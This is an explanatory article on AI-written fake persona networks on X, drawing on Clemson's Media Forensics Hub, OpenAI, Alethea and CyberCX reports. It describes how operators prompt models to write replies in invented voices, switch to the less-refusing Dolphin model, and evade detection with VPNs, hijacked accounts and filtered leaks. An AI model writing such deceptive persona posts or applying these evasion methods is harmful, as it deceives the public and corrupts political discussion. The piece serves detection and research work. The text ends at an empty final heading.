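# Darren Linvill on AI-written fake personas and bot networks on X

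## Who is Darren Linvill, and how does an AI-written persona network work?

Darren Linvill is a professor of communication at Clemson University in South Carolina who studies deception on social media. He and the economist Patrick Warren direct the university's Media Forensics Hub, a research group that traces covert campaigns on X (formerly Twitter) and other platforms. Some of the campaigns the Hub has exposed since 2024 used large language models (LLMs), AI systems like the one behind ChatGPT that write text in response to instructions. The operators used the models to write posts and replies in the voice of invented people. Some operators revealed their use of AI by publishing a model's remarks along with the propaganda.

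According to the Media Forensics Hub, Linvill and Warren began working together in 2017, when they uncovered more than 3 million tweets by Russian trolls (people who run accounts under false identities). Linvill's Clemson University staff profile adds that the two worked with Twitter and Facebook to suspend hundreds of accounts, some of which they had traced to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid staff to pose as Americans online. They study AI networks with other researchers. Morgan Wack, a political scientist then at the Hub, is the first author of its report on Rwanda, and Ella Murray, a Clemson graduate, is the first author of three reports from 2026.

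### What language models changed

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. On X, it usually uses inauthentic accounts, which have a false identity and a hidden purpose. Each account presents a persona, an invented person with a name, picture, biography, opinions and habits. Researchers call a set of these accounts a network when they judge that one operator runs them all. Attribution is the separate task of working out who that operator is and how confident one can be about it.

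Before LLMs, an operator who wanted many posts could hire writers or copy the same text across accounts. Writers produced varied, plausible posts, but they had to be paid and worked at human speed. Copying was cheap but made a network easier to detect. Researchers call identical text posted by many accounts copypasta, and Wack explained in an article carried by allAfrica (2024) that it exposed most earlier influence networks in Africa. Platforms can also search for repeated text automatically. According to Africa Confidential's *Pro-Kigali propagandists caught using Artificial Intelligence tools* (2024), X regularly removed mass postings of Rwandan government talking points in the years when they were worded identically.

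*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes older social bots as programs that followed fixed rules. They could spam, follow other accounts and amplify a message, but they could not keep up a convincing persona or a natural conversation. An LLM can do both, and it can word the same message differently every time, so the operator gets roughly the variety of a team of writers at nearly the speed of copying.

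### The working parts

Outside researchers see only the finished posts, so they have to infer how a network operates from its accounts' behavior and mistakes. The company that supplies the model has a better view of the steps in between. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) explains that operators typically turn to a model after they have acquired their accounts and before they publish anything. One network in that report, which OpenAI named "Bet Bot", illustrates how the parts work together. It tried to lure people to gambling sites and had no consistent politics, but the same setup would work for a political campaign.

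The first part is the persona. Bet Bot's operators used OpenAI's models to write biographies, gave the accounts AI-generated profile pictures and sports banners, and said that some of them lived in Manchester or Liverpool. They were careless, using the same face on more than one account and naming one account "KobeBryantJohnson". Other operators steal pictures. Yang and Menczer studied a network of 1,140 accounts, which they called fox8, that promoted cryptocurrency and posted selfies stolen from Instagram and elsewhere. A persona also needs habits, so a fake account may chat about sport for most of the day and only occasionally turn to its real purpose.

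The next step is choosing which posts to answer. A new fake account has almost no genuine followers, so posts on its own page go unread. A reply appears under someone else's post, where that person's readers may see it. Bet Bot typically picked short conversations that more than one person had already joined. An automated account that mainly or only posts replies is called a reply bot. The 686 accounts that Linvill and Warren found in the American election campaign posted only replies (*Digital Yard Signs*, 2024).

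The chosen post then goes to the model with a prompt, an instruction for what to write. The prompt might set the side to take, the length and the subjects to avoid. The operator can also give the model a system prompt, a standing instruction that applies to every answer. The model returns a few sentences, and software publishes them under the persona's name.

Some networks generate replies without giving the model the posts they are replying to. OpenAI found one that attacked associates of the late Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny by posting comments under their tweets. OpenAI saw no sign that the operators had ever shown those tweets to the model. They had generated general criticism and posted it as replies. A fake reply is therefore weak evidence that a model processed the post above it.

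### How the model's own words get published

No step in this chain requires a person to read the text before it goes out. Skipping that review is much of why the method is fast, but it also causes problems because the model does not always produce a usable post.

Companies train commercial models to refuse certain requests, and in 2023 these refusal messages typically contained an apology followed by "as an AI language model". Posting software with no filter publishes them like any other reply. Yang and Menczer found 1,205 self-revealing posts among the recent tweets of the fox8 accounts. About 81% came from requests for hateful or otherwise harmful content. Another 12% came from tasks the model could not perform, such as browsing Twitter to read the tweet it was supposed to answer. In *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs*, Menczer later attributed the discovery to coders who were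 "a bit sloppy".

Refusals are a skewed sample of an operator's prompts, since the model answers harmless ones without comment, and Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that most of the network's prompts were malicious. The phrase "as an ai language model" also proves little by itself. They searched Twitter for it and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. When they checked 100 of those accounts by hand, 76 looked like real people sharing something ChatGPT had written. They identified the network only after noticing that some of the remaining accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites.

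In a prompt leak, by contrast, the model follows its instructions but adds an introduction to the answer or a note on how it followed them, and the addition goes out with the post. This is usually more useful to an investigator because it can reveal what the operator asked for. Both kinds of error suggest that nobody is checking the posts. An analyst who spoke to the German broadcaster DW about another AI network aimed at the American elections doubted that anyone read its tweets before they went out, since a reader would have caught the many mistakes.

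### The pro-Kagame network in Rwanda

In late May 2024 Forbidden Stories, a Paris-based consortium of journalists, published Rwanda Classified, an investigation into the suspicious death of the Rwandan journalist John Williams Ntwali and into how President Paul Kagame's government silences critics. Posts attacking the investigation soon flooded X. The Hub's researchers investigated where the posts came from, and in June *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) described a coordinated network behind them.

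They identified at least 464 accounts, which had produced over 650,000 posts since January, or about 1,400 each in less than six months. According to the report's breakdown, cited in VOA's *AI helps expose AI-generated disinformation in Rwandan presidential campaign* (2024), 52% of the content concerned the conflict in eastern Congo, 16% attacked Kagame's critics, and the rest praised the president's record. The most common hashtag, #DisarmFDLR, appeared in over 145,000 posts, more than a fifth of the total. The FDLR is an armed group in eastern Congo whose founders included perpetrators of the 1994 genocide. Rwanda accuses the Congolese government of supporting it, while United Nations experts have reported that Rwandan troops fight in Congo alongside M23 rebels. Seven of the network's twenty most frequent hashtags implicated the Congolese president, Félix Tshisekedi, by name.

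According to the Kenyan publication The Elephant, citing the Clemson report, accounts that had been harassing journalists switched to AI-generated chatter about the sports teams and tournaments that Rwanda sponsors. As the 15 July election approached, several began using hashtags urging people to vote for Kagame.

Wack wrote that the network rarely copied text word for word. Its operators used ChatGPT to produce similar but not identical posts, though at this volume the wording still became repetitive. Their carelessness confirmed the use of AI, because they left the instructions for producing pro-Kagame propaganda in some posts and the opening of ChatGPT's answer in others. Africa Confidential quotes a post that begins "Sure, here are 50 content ideas for thanking RPF Inkotanyi". The RPF is the Rwandan Patriotic Front, Kagame's ruling party.

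That line shows that somebody had asked for fifty posts at once, so the model was not replying to individual tweets as Bet Bot did. Other details also suggest that people were working through lists. Most of the posts went out during office hours, with fewer at weekends, which suggested to the researchers that posting was part of a day job. Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, a follow-up for Forbidden Stories, found later posts that still began with a list number. Some accounts posted far too quickly for careful manual work, so a mixture of people and software seems most likely. The Hub calls an account run this way a "cyborg".

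### What OpenAI found

OpenAI got its first lead from the Clemson report. In early July 2024 it banned a set of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Rwanda, then banned new accounts that began generating similar content. OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes people producing batches of short comments, usually with hashtags, in English, French and Kinyarwanda. Accounts on X then posted them, some at hundreds of tweets an hour. Occasionally many accounts posted the same tweet, so the network still used some copypasta.

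The Clemson team had inferred from public posts that the network was using ChatGPT. OpenAI found the activity and traced it to Rwanda. Its confirmation is stronger than one from a second team of outside researchers could have been, because OpenAI could look at the ChatGPT accounts themselves.

It attributed the campaign only to "individuals in Rwanda" and named no ministry, party office or contractor. The Media Forensics Hub is similarly careful in its own summary, calling the campaign "RPF-aligned". VOA reported that Kagame's government had launched it, which may be true, but neither investigation established that. VOA also implied that AI was used for all 650,000 posts. OpenAI estimated that the tweets it traced numbered "at least in the thousands", and its case study is about election messages, whereas more than half of what the Clemson team counted was about Congo. It remains unclear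 how many of the 650,000 posts a model wrote.

OpenAI also looked at engagement, meaning likes, reposts and replies, which X counts separately from views. None of the posts it examined got past single digits on any of these measures, and many got nothing. The hashtags did better, with one or another among the top ten trends in Rwanda at times during the investigation. But the RPF's official account, with over 300,000 followers, was repeatedly posting one of the same hashtags, and OpenAI concluded that open sources could not show how much the AI-written posts had contributed. It rated the network as potentially in the second of six categories on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation reaches beyond its own accounts.

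Likes may be a poor measure of the network's effect. Wack told Hervada that the apparent aim of the #RwandaClassified posts was to discredit the investigation and make the relevant information harder to find. The 464 accounts produced 44% of all tweets with that hashtag in the days after publication, so a reader who searched for it would have seen many of their posts, even if nobody had liked them.

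Linvill takes a similar view of a Russian campaign that researchers call Storm-1516. In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), he said that the people behind it are trying to change the conversation and do not need to change anyone's mind. He, Warren and their co-authors followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. On average, each story accounted for about 8% of the discussion of Zelenskyy on X in the week after it appeared. That campaign relied mostly on influencers with real audiences, so the figure does not show what a few hundred fake personas can do.

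The bans did not stop the Rwandan network. In February 2025, as M23 rebels advanced in eastern Congo, Hervada found it more active than before and still using generative AI. One account from the 2024 list, whose profile picture was an altered photograph of an Algerian actress, posted 40 tweets in 11 minutes calling for sanctions on Congo. Freedom House's internet freedom report *Rwanda* notes that accounts using similar tactics harassed Belgian officials after Rwanda broke off relations with Belgium in March 2025. In 2026 The Elephant counted over 100 accounts that commented whenever the exiled journalist Samuel Baker Byansi, who had worked on Rwanda Classified, posted about Kagame. It did not establish whether the 2024 operators ran these accounts.

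## What did the 686-account network in the 2024 US election do?

The accounts in the network that Linvill and Warren described on September 30, 2024, five weeks before the US presidential election, posed as American conservatives. They posted only replies, and software seems to have generated each reply for the specific post it answered. The network was more automated than the Rwandan one, whose operators apparently asked ChatGPT for posts in batches.

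The two researchers identified at least 686 accounts and over 130,000 posts, or about 190 posts per account, compared with 1,400 per account in the Rwandan network. They date the network's start to March 2024 in their key findings, but in the body of the report they date the first post to January 23. The January date is probably better, since it refers to a specific post.

### The accounts and their targets

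Every account had a European-sounding first and last name. Only a minority had a biography, and those leaned conservative, with lines such as "Christ is King!" and "Girl Mom :)". Many profile pictures were simple cartoon characters. Others showed Donald Trump, traditional families, Christian symbols or military scenes. Profile banners often matched the pictures in look or theme, so Linvill and Warren concluded that a person had made at least some of the design choices.

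Many of the accounts' posts were non-political replies to posts about professional and college football, hockey, basketball and baseball, probably meant to make the accounts look genuine to other users, to X or to both. The researchers don't say how many posts were about sports, so the number of political posts is lower than 130,000 by an unknown amount.

The political replies covered seven races and two issues.

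| Target | Position | Timing and volume |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential election | For Trump; against Joe Biden, then Kamala Harris and Tim Walz | Low until just before the Biden–Trump debate in late June, then over 1,000 replies on several days |
| Ohio Senate, Republican primary | For Frank LaRose, against Bernie Moreno, who won | Over 1,200 posts around the March 19 vote |
| Arizona House seat, Republican primary | For Blake Masters, against Abraham Hamadeh, who won | Over 2,800 posts around the July 30 vote |
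| Senator Tammy Baldwin (Democrat, Wisconsin) | Against | Throughout the campaign, except for a break in May and June |
| Senators Bob Casey, Jon Tester and Sherrod Brown (Democrats) | Against | Short bursts in May and June |
| World Health Organization (WHO) pandemic treaty | Against | May |
| North Carolina's voter ID law | For | Three periods between late March and early September |

The report's count of five Senate races includes Ohio twice, once for the Republican primary and once for Brown's seat. Some targets also overlap. In May, the same posts opposed the WHO treaty and attacked Senators Casey, Tester and Brown over it.

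Only about 3% of all posts were about the two primaries, and in both the accounts backed the loser. But these posts reveal a good deal about the operator, because somebody who simply wanted Republicans to win would have had little reason to write 4,000 posts about contests between Republicans.

Few of the political posts contained outright falsehoods. Most offered opinions and gave the false impression that a real person held them.

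### What the leaks revealed

Linvill and Warren relied mainly on prompt leaks to work out how the operator used AI. On May 7 the account @ConorCordell9 replied to Senator Brown with a greeting, described itself as "an AI language model trained by OpenAI" and offered to answer questions. Linvill and Warren concluded that the operator seemed to have started with OpenAI's technology. That conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because some other developers' models learned from ChatGPT's answers and wrongly describe themselves the same way.

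In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model that its creator, Eric Hartford, tuned to refuse fewer requests. The evidence for Dolphin is firmer because its name often appeared in the posts. Dolphin is an open model that people can run on their own machines, so the operator no longer needed a company that could refuse requests or close an account. The switch also made the operation harder to investigate, since there may be no company records for Dolphin's posts like those that let OpenAI confirm the Rwandan case.

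Dolphin often added a note on how its answer met the request, and these notes exposed parts of the instructions:

- A cheerful post about the baseball player Tyler O'Neill ended with a note that it "does not mention gambling or exceed the character limit". The operator had therefore banned a subject and set a maximum length.
- A post accusing the left of attacking democracy came with the explanation that the user wanted "a response from a right-wing perspective".
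- A post demanding a border wall carried a note that it did not mention Israel, as the instructions required.

A note under a hockey post shows most clearly how the network worked. According to the note, the reply did not repeat "any of the content from the original tweet". An instruction not to repeat the tweet makes sense only if the software had passed it to the model, which the operators of the anti-Navalny network apparently never did. The American network's political replies also took up whatever issue the original post raised. Its operators could therefore use one short set of instructions to generate comments on immigration, the economy or a candidate's latest speech without writing talking points for each.

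The model did not reliably follow its instructions. One post leaked an instruction banning hashtags and also contained a hashtag. Other posts included phrases that made no sense in a political argument, such as a remark about saving kittens. Linvill and Warren matched these phrases to a system prompt that Hartford had published on a blog to make Dolphin as compliant as possible. Even so, the model sometimes refused to write a tweet, and the network posted the refusal as a reply.

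The network's output rose markedly from mid-June, at about the time it switched models. A model that refused fewer requests may have made it easier to post in volume, but the presidential debate took place the same month and would explain the increase just as well.

### Why a yard sign?

By mid-September the posts had received 5,584 reactions (2,453 reposts and 3,131 likes), or about one for every 23 posts and eight per account. The average account had about 24 followers, most of them apparently fake.

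A typical post still received several dozen views because the posts were replies. If "several dozen" means 36, the posts got more than 800 views for every like or repost. This figure is rough because the number of views on a typical post may differ from the average.

Such numbers would be dismal for a campaign that wanted to start conversations or build a following, but the operator seems to have wanted neither, since the accounts never answered replies. Linvill and Warren compare the posts to the yard signs that Americans put in front of their homes before an election. A yard sign gives no reasons for its message, but it shows passers-by that somebody who lives there supports the candidate, and a street full of signs makes the candidate look popular. Similarly, a reader scrolling through a thread would see one apparent stranger after another praising Trump or criticizing Baldwin, and might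 conclude that many people felt that way. Views are therefore a better measure than likes of whether the method had a chance to work.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call this aim "synthetic consensus", an illusion of majority agreement that works because people adjust their opinions to their peers more than to evidence. Their main concern is groups of AI agents that remember earlier exchanges, adapt to people's reactions and operate on several platforms. The 2024 network was much cruder. Its accounts varied their wording and apparently ran with little supervision, but Linvill and Warren report no sign that they learned from what happened to their posts. Schroeder and colleagues also describe the harm to democracy as possible under certain conditions.

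Real yard signs offer only limited support for the theory. Green, Krasno and colleagues (2015), in *The effects of lawn signs on vote outcomes*, placed signs in randomly chosen voting precincts during four American elections. On average, the signs raised the vote share of the side that used them by 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7. But in three of the four experiments, campaign workers or volunteers planted the signs, mostly along roads, where they are weak evidence of what the neighbors think. Supporters put signs in their own yards only in the fourth, a mayoral primary in Albany, New York. The estimated effect there was a loss of 1.4 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Green and colleagues took this to suggest that the neighbors' support had not created a meaningful bandwagon effect, but the standard error is so large that the true effect could have been a substantial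 gain or loss.

A fake reply also comes from a stranger, whose opinion may count for less than a neighbor's. The comparison explains well what the operator was trying to do, but it is not evidence that the method worked. Linvill told Axios that AI-written posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters (*AI is already making it easier to spread election lies*, 2024).

### Who ran it?

Linvill and Warren did not name an operator. They thought it "highly unlikely" that a single ideologue or hobbyist ran the network, given the number of accounts, the effort put into their design and the technical skill involved. They also doubted that a foreign government was behind it, because the combination of candidates and issues did not suggest one. They wrote that a domestic campaign was "possible, if not likely". Axios put this more firmly, reporting that the researchers believed the operators were likely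 acting on behalf of a domestic political group.

The argument against a lone operator is not very strong. The 686 accounts appeared at a steady rate between late January and mid-September, about three a day, which one person could manage. The software would have needed little attention once it was running. The system prompt required no expertise, since the operator could copy it from Hartford's blog.

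Elise Thomas, an analyst who investigates online influence campaigns, studied a different pro-Trump network that also used AI. Thomas had found several dozen accounts at first and more later, and wrote that the network "could also easily be the work of just one person", as quoted in DW's *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024). The matching banners and pictures in the Clemson case suggest more work than a casual hobbyist would put in. But the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people run a network when a model writes the posts.

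The case that a foreign state was not behind the network is stronger, although narrow targeting alone does not rule one out. Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024) describes Chinese operations against individual Republicans below the presidential level, including Representative Barry Moore and Senator Marsha Blackburn, with some accounts promoting their opponents. The targeted Republicans had advocated policies against China, so the motive was plain. It is much harder to see why a foreign government would care whether Masters or Hamadeh won a House primary in Arizona, or whether voters in North Carolina had to show identification.

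The targets therefore make a domestic operator the most plausible. It could have been a campaign, an advocacy group or a wealthy individual. It could also have been a consultancy working for several clients, which would explain why the accounts moved between such different causes. None of the published evidence shows that LaRose, Masters, Trump or anyone on their staffs knew about the network.

An Australian case shows why it would be a mistake to assume that they did. In August 2024, according to *Generative AI Will Increase Misinformation About Disinformation* (Thomas, 2024), at least 37 accounts on X posted similar messages supporting Linda Reynolds, a former defense minister who was suing a former staff member for defamation. Some users speculated that Reynolds had paid for the posts, and several news outlets suggested a foreign actor. Reynolds's lawyer then told the court that a foreign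 state might be targeting Reynolds. Thomas found a crude network that commented on whatever was in the news, took both sides in politics and probably existed so that someone could sell its accounts as fake followers.

That explanation does not fit the American network, which consistently favored conservative positions and kept returning to Baldwin for months. But Thomas also notes that independent researchers have limited data, and that most credible attributions to states come from platforms or law enforcement, which can see more. Linvill and Warren had only the public posts and the leaks, from which they could learn a lot about what the operator wanted but almost nothing about who the operator was.

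Their report ends with the question of how many similar networks remained undiscovered. Another Clemson team, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2025), described one from the months before the same election in *Only Skin Deep AI Lifestyle Accounts Influencing Political Discourse*. It was a small group of AI-assisted accounts that posed as models, jewelry sellers and artists while promoting a single partisan view. Linvill was not an author. The work came out of a course that the Media Forensics Hub runs every semester to teach students investigative techniques, according to the Hub's *Creative Inquiry* page.

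Many of the 686 accounts displayed their politics in their pictures and could reply to almost any post. By contrast, the personas in the student report, such as a jewelry seller or an artist, had an obvious reason to talk to people who shared their interests. Fecher and colleagues think the operator probably chose these roles to reach specific online communities. Networks of this kind were still active after the election. Alethea's *PromptPasta* (2025) describes at least 400 accounts on X that used language models to promote figures and policies of the second Trump administration.

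## How are these networks detected, and is it getting harder?

Linvill and Warren could reconstruct the 686-account network largely because Dolphin kept adding notes about its instructions. Other investigators have had less evidence. When Alethea described at least 400 pro-Trump accounts in August 2025, it reported only one apparent error message from a model among tens of thousands of posts, and otherwise relied on creation dates, profile pictures and posting habits. X has better evidence but publishes little of it. Detection is getting harder for anyone outside the company because the most obvious signals are also the easiest for an operator to remove.

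### Which signals will last?

Leaked refusals and prompts will probably disappear first, since the posting software can easily hold back any text that contains a phrase such as "language model". They are good evidence of AI use but rarely identify the operator.

Real people post such phrases too, as the fox8 search showed, and a leak can be a forgery. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) examines a post from June 18, 2024 that looked like an error message from a Russian troll who had run out of credits for GPT-4o. The post included an instruction in Russian to argue for Trump. Its code was invalid and got the model's name wrong, and OpenAI concluded that somebody had apparently written it by hand. The same X account had earlier used OpenAI's models to write posts picking arguments about motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. Tweets about the forged message spread at least a thousand times further than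 the message itself.

Similar wording should last longer as a clue, because no simple filter removes it. OpenAI calls the Rwandan network's output "theme and variations", and its *Corrupt Comment* (2024) applies the same phrase to the network that attacked Navalny's associates. A short text on a fixed theme leaves the writer few choices. Suppose a post praising a president has five places where the wording can change, with four options for each. That allows 4⁵ = 1,024 different posts. If the model chooses at random, a batch of only 40 is more likely than not to contain two identical posts, and about eleven other pairs will differ in just one place. A real model has many more options, but it uses some phrases more often than others. As OpenAI points out, the more variations an operator generates, the more likely they are to resemble one another.

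Similar posts suggest a common source, but that source could be a campaign whose talking points real supporters are repeating. Similarity is also a weaker signal for reply bots that take their subject from each tweet, because their theme keeps changing. Even clearly AI-written replies may have nothing to do with politics. Willison (2026), a programmer, complains of commercial "reply guy tools" that post bland AI comments under other people's tweets.

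Creation dates are harder to disguise after the fact. Accounts registered in bulk have clustered creation dates. Most of the anti-Navalny accounts were created in December 2023, and a group of Chinese-linked accounts in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) were all created in late 2025. But many real people also join on the same day after a major world event. Alethea ruled out that explanation by checking its dates against the news. An operator can avoid the pattern by registering accounts gradually, as the operator of the 686 accounts did.

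Posting speed can show that nobody typed a text on the spot, but a person may have pasted it. Posting during regular office hours suggests paid work, but ordinary employees who tweet at work keep the same hours. Software can also post at random intervals or on any schedule the operator chooses. A crude test of activity is most likely to mistake heavy users for bots. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported complaints on Reddit that X was flagging very active people as automated.

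A stolen profile picture is weak evidence that an account is fake, because many honest users hide their faces behind pictures of film stars and cartoons. It is stronger evidence when the picture shows a private person with a different name. An AI-generated face avoids this check because there is no original to find. A hijacked account is an even better disguise, because it has an old creation date, genuine followers and a history of real posts. The main outward sign of hijacking is an abrupt change of subject or language, which can also happen when people move abroad or find a new interest.

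X's own records should remain useful after all of these signals stop working, and in November 2025 the company began to publish a small part of them. According to Indicator, a page called "About this account" shows the country or region where an account is based, how often it has changed its username and whether it connects through the web or a particular country's app store. This can expose a false claim about where somebody lives, but it cannot show who employs them. An operator can also change the apparent location with a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another country.

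The labels are also sometimes wrong. Social Media Today reported that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted errors on some older accounts, particularly those created through a VPN. Bier then promised accuracy of "nearly 99.99%", according to Fortune (2025), which noted that X showed the American author Hank Green as based in Japan. A mistake can have serious consequences. Michigan Public (2025) describes a man in Gaza whose account X had labeled as connected through the British app store. The Israeli government cited the account as one of several fake Gazans. The man replied with a video filmed in front of tents, saying he had left Gaza only once, in 2012, to study in London.

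### The pro-Trump reply network of 2024–25

Alethea's 400 accounts first posted shortly before the 2024 election and were still active in the summer of 2025. Like the 686 accounts, they posted only replies, usually within 5 to 15 minutes of the original post and sometimes within one. Over 90 days they averaged 390 posts a day, or about one per account. Most shared a creation date with others in the network, and most used pictures taken from real users, stock photo sites or obscure memes.

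The accounts were active between about 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Eastern time and posted very little at weekends. Alethea treats this as a sign of coordination. But part of the pattern may come from whom the accounts reply to, since an account that replies to politicians and news outlets within minutes will post when they do. That would explain the quiet nights better than the quiet weekends.

To identify the model, Alethea tried to reproduce the one apparent error message with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Llama and others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash returned exactly the same words after a request that might have broken its rules, though at other times it answered the same request normally. Alethea also asked Gemini where the message came from, and it named a Google model. That answer is weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at identifying which model wrote a sentence. The word-for-word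 match is stronger evidence, but it supports only the conclusion that Gemini wrote some of the posts.

The varied wording caused trouble for Alethea's detection software, Artemis, because changing a single word is enough to defeat a search for copypasta. Posts about Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, repeated the words "honest" and "transparent" in different sentences. An analyst can loosen the test to catch posts that are merely similar, at the risk of catching real Trump supporters who also call Leavitt honest. Artemis therefore relied mainly on account details and posting behavior. Alethea sells Artemis, so it has a commercial interest in the view that AI makes networks hard to find without special tools. But Yang and Menczer had reached much the same conclusion about fox8, which they could detect from the accounts' coordination but not from the text alone.

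The accounts also contradicted each other and themselves. In May and June 2025 a cluster of about 140 accounts began posting about the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Many praised Attorney General Pam Bondi for signaling that the files would come out. On July 7 the Justice Department announced that it would not release a "client list". Some accounts defended the decision, while others attacked Bondi and Trump. One that had praised Bondi called Epstein an agent of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Another account praised the television host Rachel Maddow in January and condemned her in May.

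Alethea's report suggests that the models were reflecting the general mood online instead of following a script. In a web post, Alethea adds that the software drew on partisan sources that disagreed. A simpler mechanism might be enough, since a model told to reply to an angry post about Epstein as a sympathetic conservative will probably write something angry. Contradictions are a useful clue when no event explains them, but after July 7 real Trump supporters were divided too.

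The Insider's *Researchers uncover an American botnet supporting the Trump administration* credits Clemson's Hub and Alethea with first detecting the network. It also reports a larger count by the research group Antibot4Navalny, which found more than 1,360 accounts, about 80% of them created in September and October 2024. A quarter of the posts were posted at a rate of over 200 words a minute, faster than a person could write them.

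The Insider writes that the network "received 123,000 replies" and 4.7 million views over ten months, but the accounts almost certainly posted those replies. That would be about 410 replies a day, close to Alethea's 390, with 38 views each, similar to the posts of the 686 accounts. Antibot4Navalny counted more than three times as many accounts as Alethea for nearly the same daily output, so many of the extra accounts must have posted rarely or stopped before Alethea's 90-day period began. The Insider also reports that nearly half of the posts got likes or comments. That implies at least one reaction for every 80 or so views, roughly ten times the rate of the 2024 network. Other bots may have supplied some of these reactions.

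The network favored Frank LaRose, Ohio's secretary of state, among others. The 686 accounts had also supported him for the Senate. Most of the new accounts were created in the weeks around Linvill and Warren's report of September 30, 2024, so the same operator could have been starting again. Neither Alethea nor The Insider makes that connection, and two operators on the same side could easily have both supported LaRose. Alethea did not attribute the network to anyone.

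Futurism quotes Linvill telling NBC News that the accounts were there "to just be occasionally seen in those replies". This also helps them avoid detection, because accounts that don't need followers have little reason to follow or repost each other. They therefore leave fewer of the connections that tied the fox8 accounts together.

### "A New Brood" and Green Cicada

On February 2, *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) described a better-disguised network. Its 130 accounts posed as 62 Americans, 41 Filipinos and 27 Australians. According to the Australian news site Crikey, the operators had stolen all 27 Australian accounts from real people. Several of the accounts had posted about different subjects before June 2025.

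Crikey reports that the Australian accounts had an average of 650 followers, but also mentions hijacked profiles with as many as 68,000. The two figures cannot describe the same group if the average is a mean, because 27 accounts with a mean of 650 followers have only 17,550 in total. The largest profiles may have belonged to the American or Filipino groups.

One supposedly Australian account called itself an anarcho-communist and posted mostly about national politics, LGBTQIA+ rights and life in Ballarat, a city in Victoria. In mid-November 2025 it spent several days sharing Filipino-language posts by Zaldy Co, a fugitive former congressman who was trying to implicate President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. in a corruption scandal. Accounts from all three national groups promoted Co's accusations that month, which is better evidence of coordination than similar phrasing would be.

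One account in the network also exposed its use of AI by asking readers to "provide me with the news event" so that it could write a post. The operators' prompt evidently had a space for a news event, which the software had left blank. At least some of the network's posts were therefore based on news events, whereas the American networks replied to other people's tweets.

X's location labels placed many of the Australian personas in Australia, probably because the operators used VPNs, but showed other accounts in the network connecting through the "China Android App". One account posing as an American recommended a farmers' market with a picture that carried the watermark of China's state broadcaster. Eight of the 130 accounts had information pointing directly to China. A real emigrant from China might also use a phone set up there, and the case for linking the other accounts to China depends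 on their coordination with these eight. Murray and colleagues consider it "very likely" that the network originated in China, but they could not prove that the Chinese government ran it.

They also see it as the return of Green Cicada, a network that the Australian security company CyberCX had exposed a year and a half earlier. *Green Cicada Network* (2024) describes at least 5,000 accounts, most of them dormant, that a single LLM-based system almost certainly controlled. The system reworded real users' divisive posts and published them as new posts and replies. CyberCX linked the network to a researcher affiliated with Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and thought it was probably still in development. Crikey reported that some of the accounts posted a model's statement that "I must follow the guidelines and principles set by the Chinese government".

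The Clemson team found that the two networks had similar phrasing, word counts, hashtags and structure. Similar phrasing and length are weaker evidence of a common operator when a model writes the posts than when people do, because two unrelated operators who give the same model similar instructions will get similar text. The shared structure is probably better evidence.

CyberCX watched the operators correct errors and warned that a mature version would be "extremely difficult for parties other than X to detect". The 2026 accounts only partly support that warning, because they were better disguised but still leaked prompts. X took only sporadic action against the 2024 network, according to TechNadu's *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign*. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *X’s pro-China takedown highlights a bigger transparency gap* (2026)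 notes that X suspended the 2026 accounts after Crikey asked about them. X's own pages had been showing the "China Android App" label before then.

### How many networks go unseen?

Like fox8, the Rwandan, American and Chinese networks all published text that their operators should have caught. Investigators therefore know most about careless operators, and they cannot tell from these cases how many careful ones there are.

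Menczer, writing in Stuff in February 2026, calls fox8 "only the tip of the iceberg" because better programmers can filter out revealing posts or use open models without safeguards. His inference is reasonable because concealment is easy, but it doesn't measure how many networks are hidden. Without such posts, some detection tools work poorly. Botometer, a bot detector from Menczer's own laboratory, could not distinguish the fox8 accounts from people, and neither could models trained to recognize AI-written text. Menczer expects researchers to keep finding useful patterns in timing, movement through the network and how stories develop. This takes large amounts of data, and X ended free academic access after the fox8 study.

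Reading posts carefully is not a reliable way to identify bots. *AI Among Us*, a University of Notre Dame paper from February 2024, describes an experiment in which people discussed politics with each other and with bots on a private version of the social network Mastodon. Over three four-day rounds, GPT-4, Llama-2-Chat and Claude 2 took turns writing for ten personas. Participants knew that bots were present, but 58% of their judgments were wrong. This isn't necessarily worse than guessing, since the chance rate depends on how many accounts were bots. Results differed little between models. Models have improved greatly since then, so people are unlikely to do better now. An investigator who can compare hundreds of accounts has an advantage over the participants.

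Even when a network is known, most of its accounts may remain undetected. If Antibot4Navalny's count is right, Alethea's "at least 400" covered less than a third of the accounts. Before most of these cases, Linvill, Warren and colleagues (2024) warned of a related problem in *Where Do Trolls Say They Are?*, arguing that studies of one or a few campaigns can miss tactics that other countries use. They examined where accounts claimed to be located, using Twitter's archive of nearly 90,000 accounts from at least 22 state-backed actors. This sample was much broader, but it too contained only accounts that Twitter had caught.

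AI companies can see prompts that never reach X, but only from people who use their services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns. The reports indicated that the campaigns involved at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and models run on the operators' own systems. In June, OpenAI described another Chinese team that had asked ChatGPT to help write work reports, which discussed backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from noticing coordination.

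### What X can see

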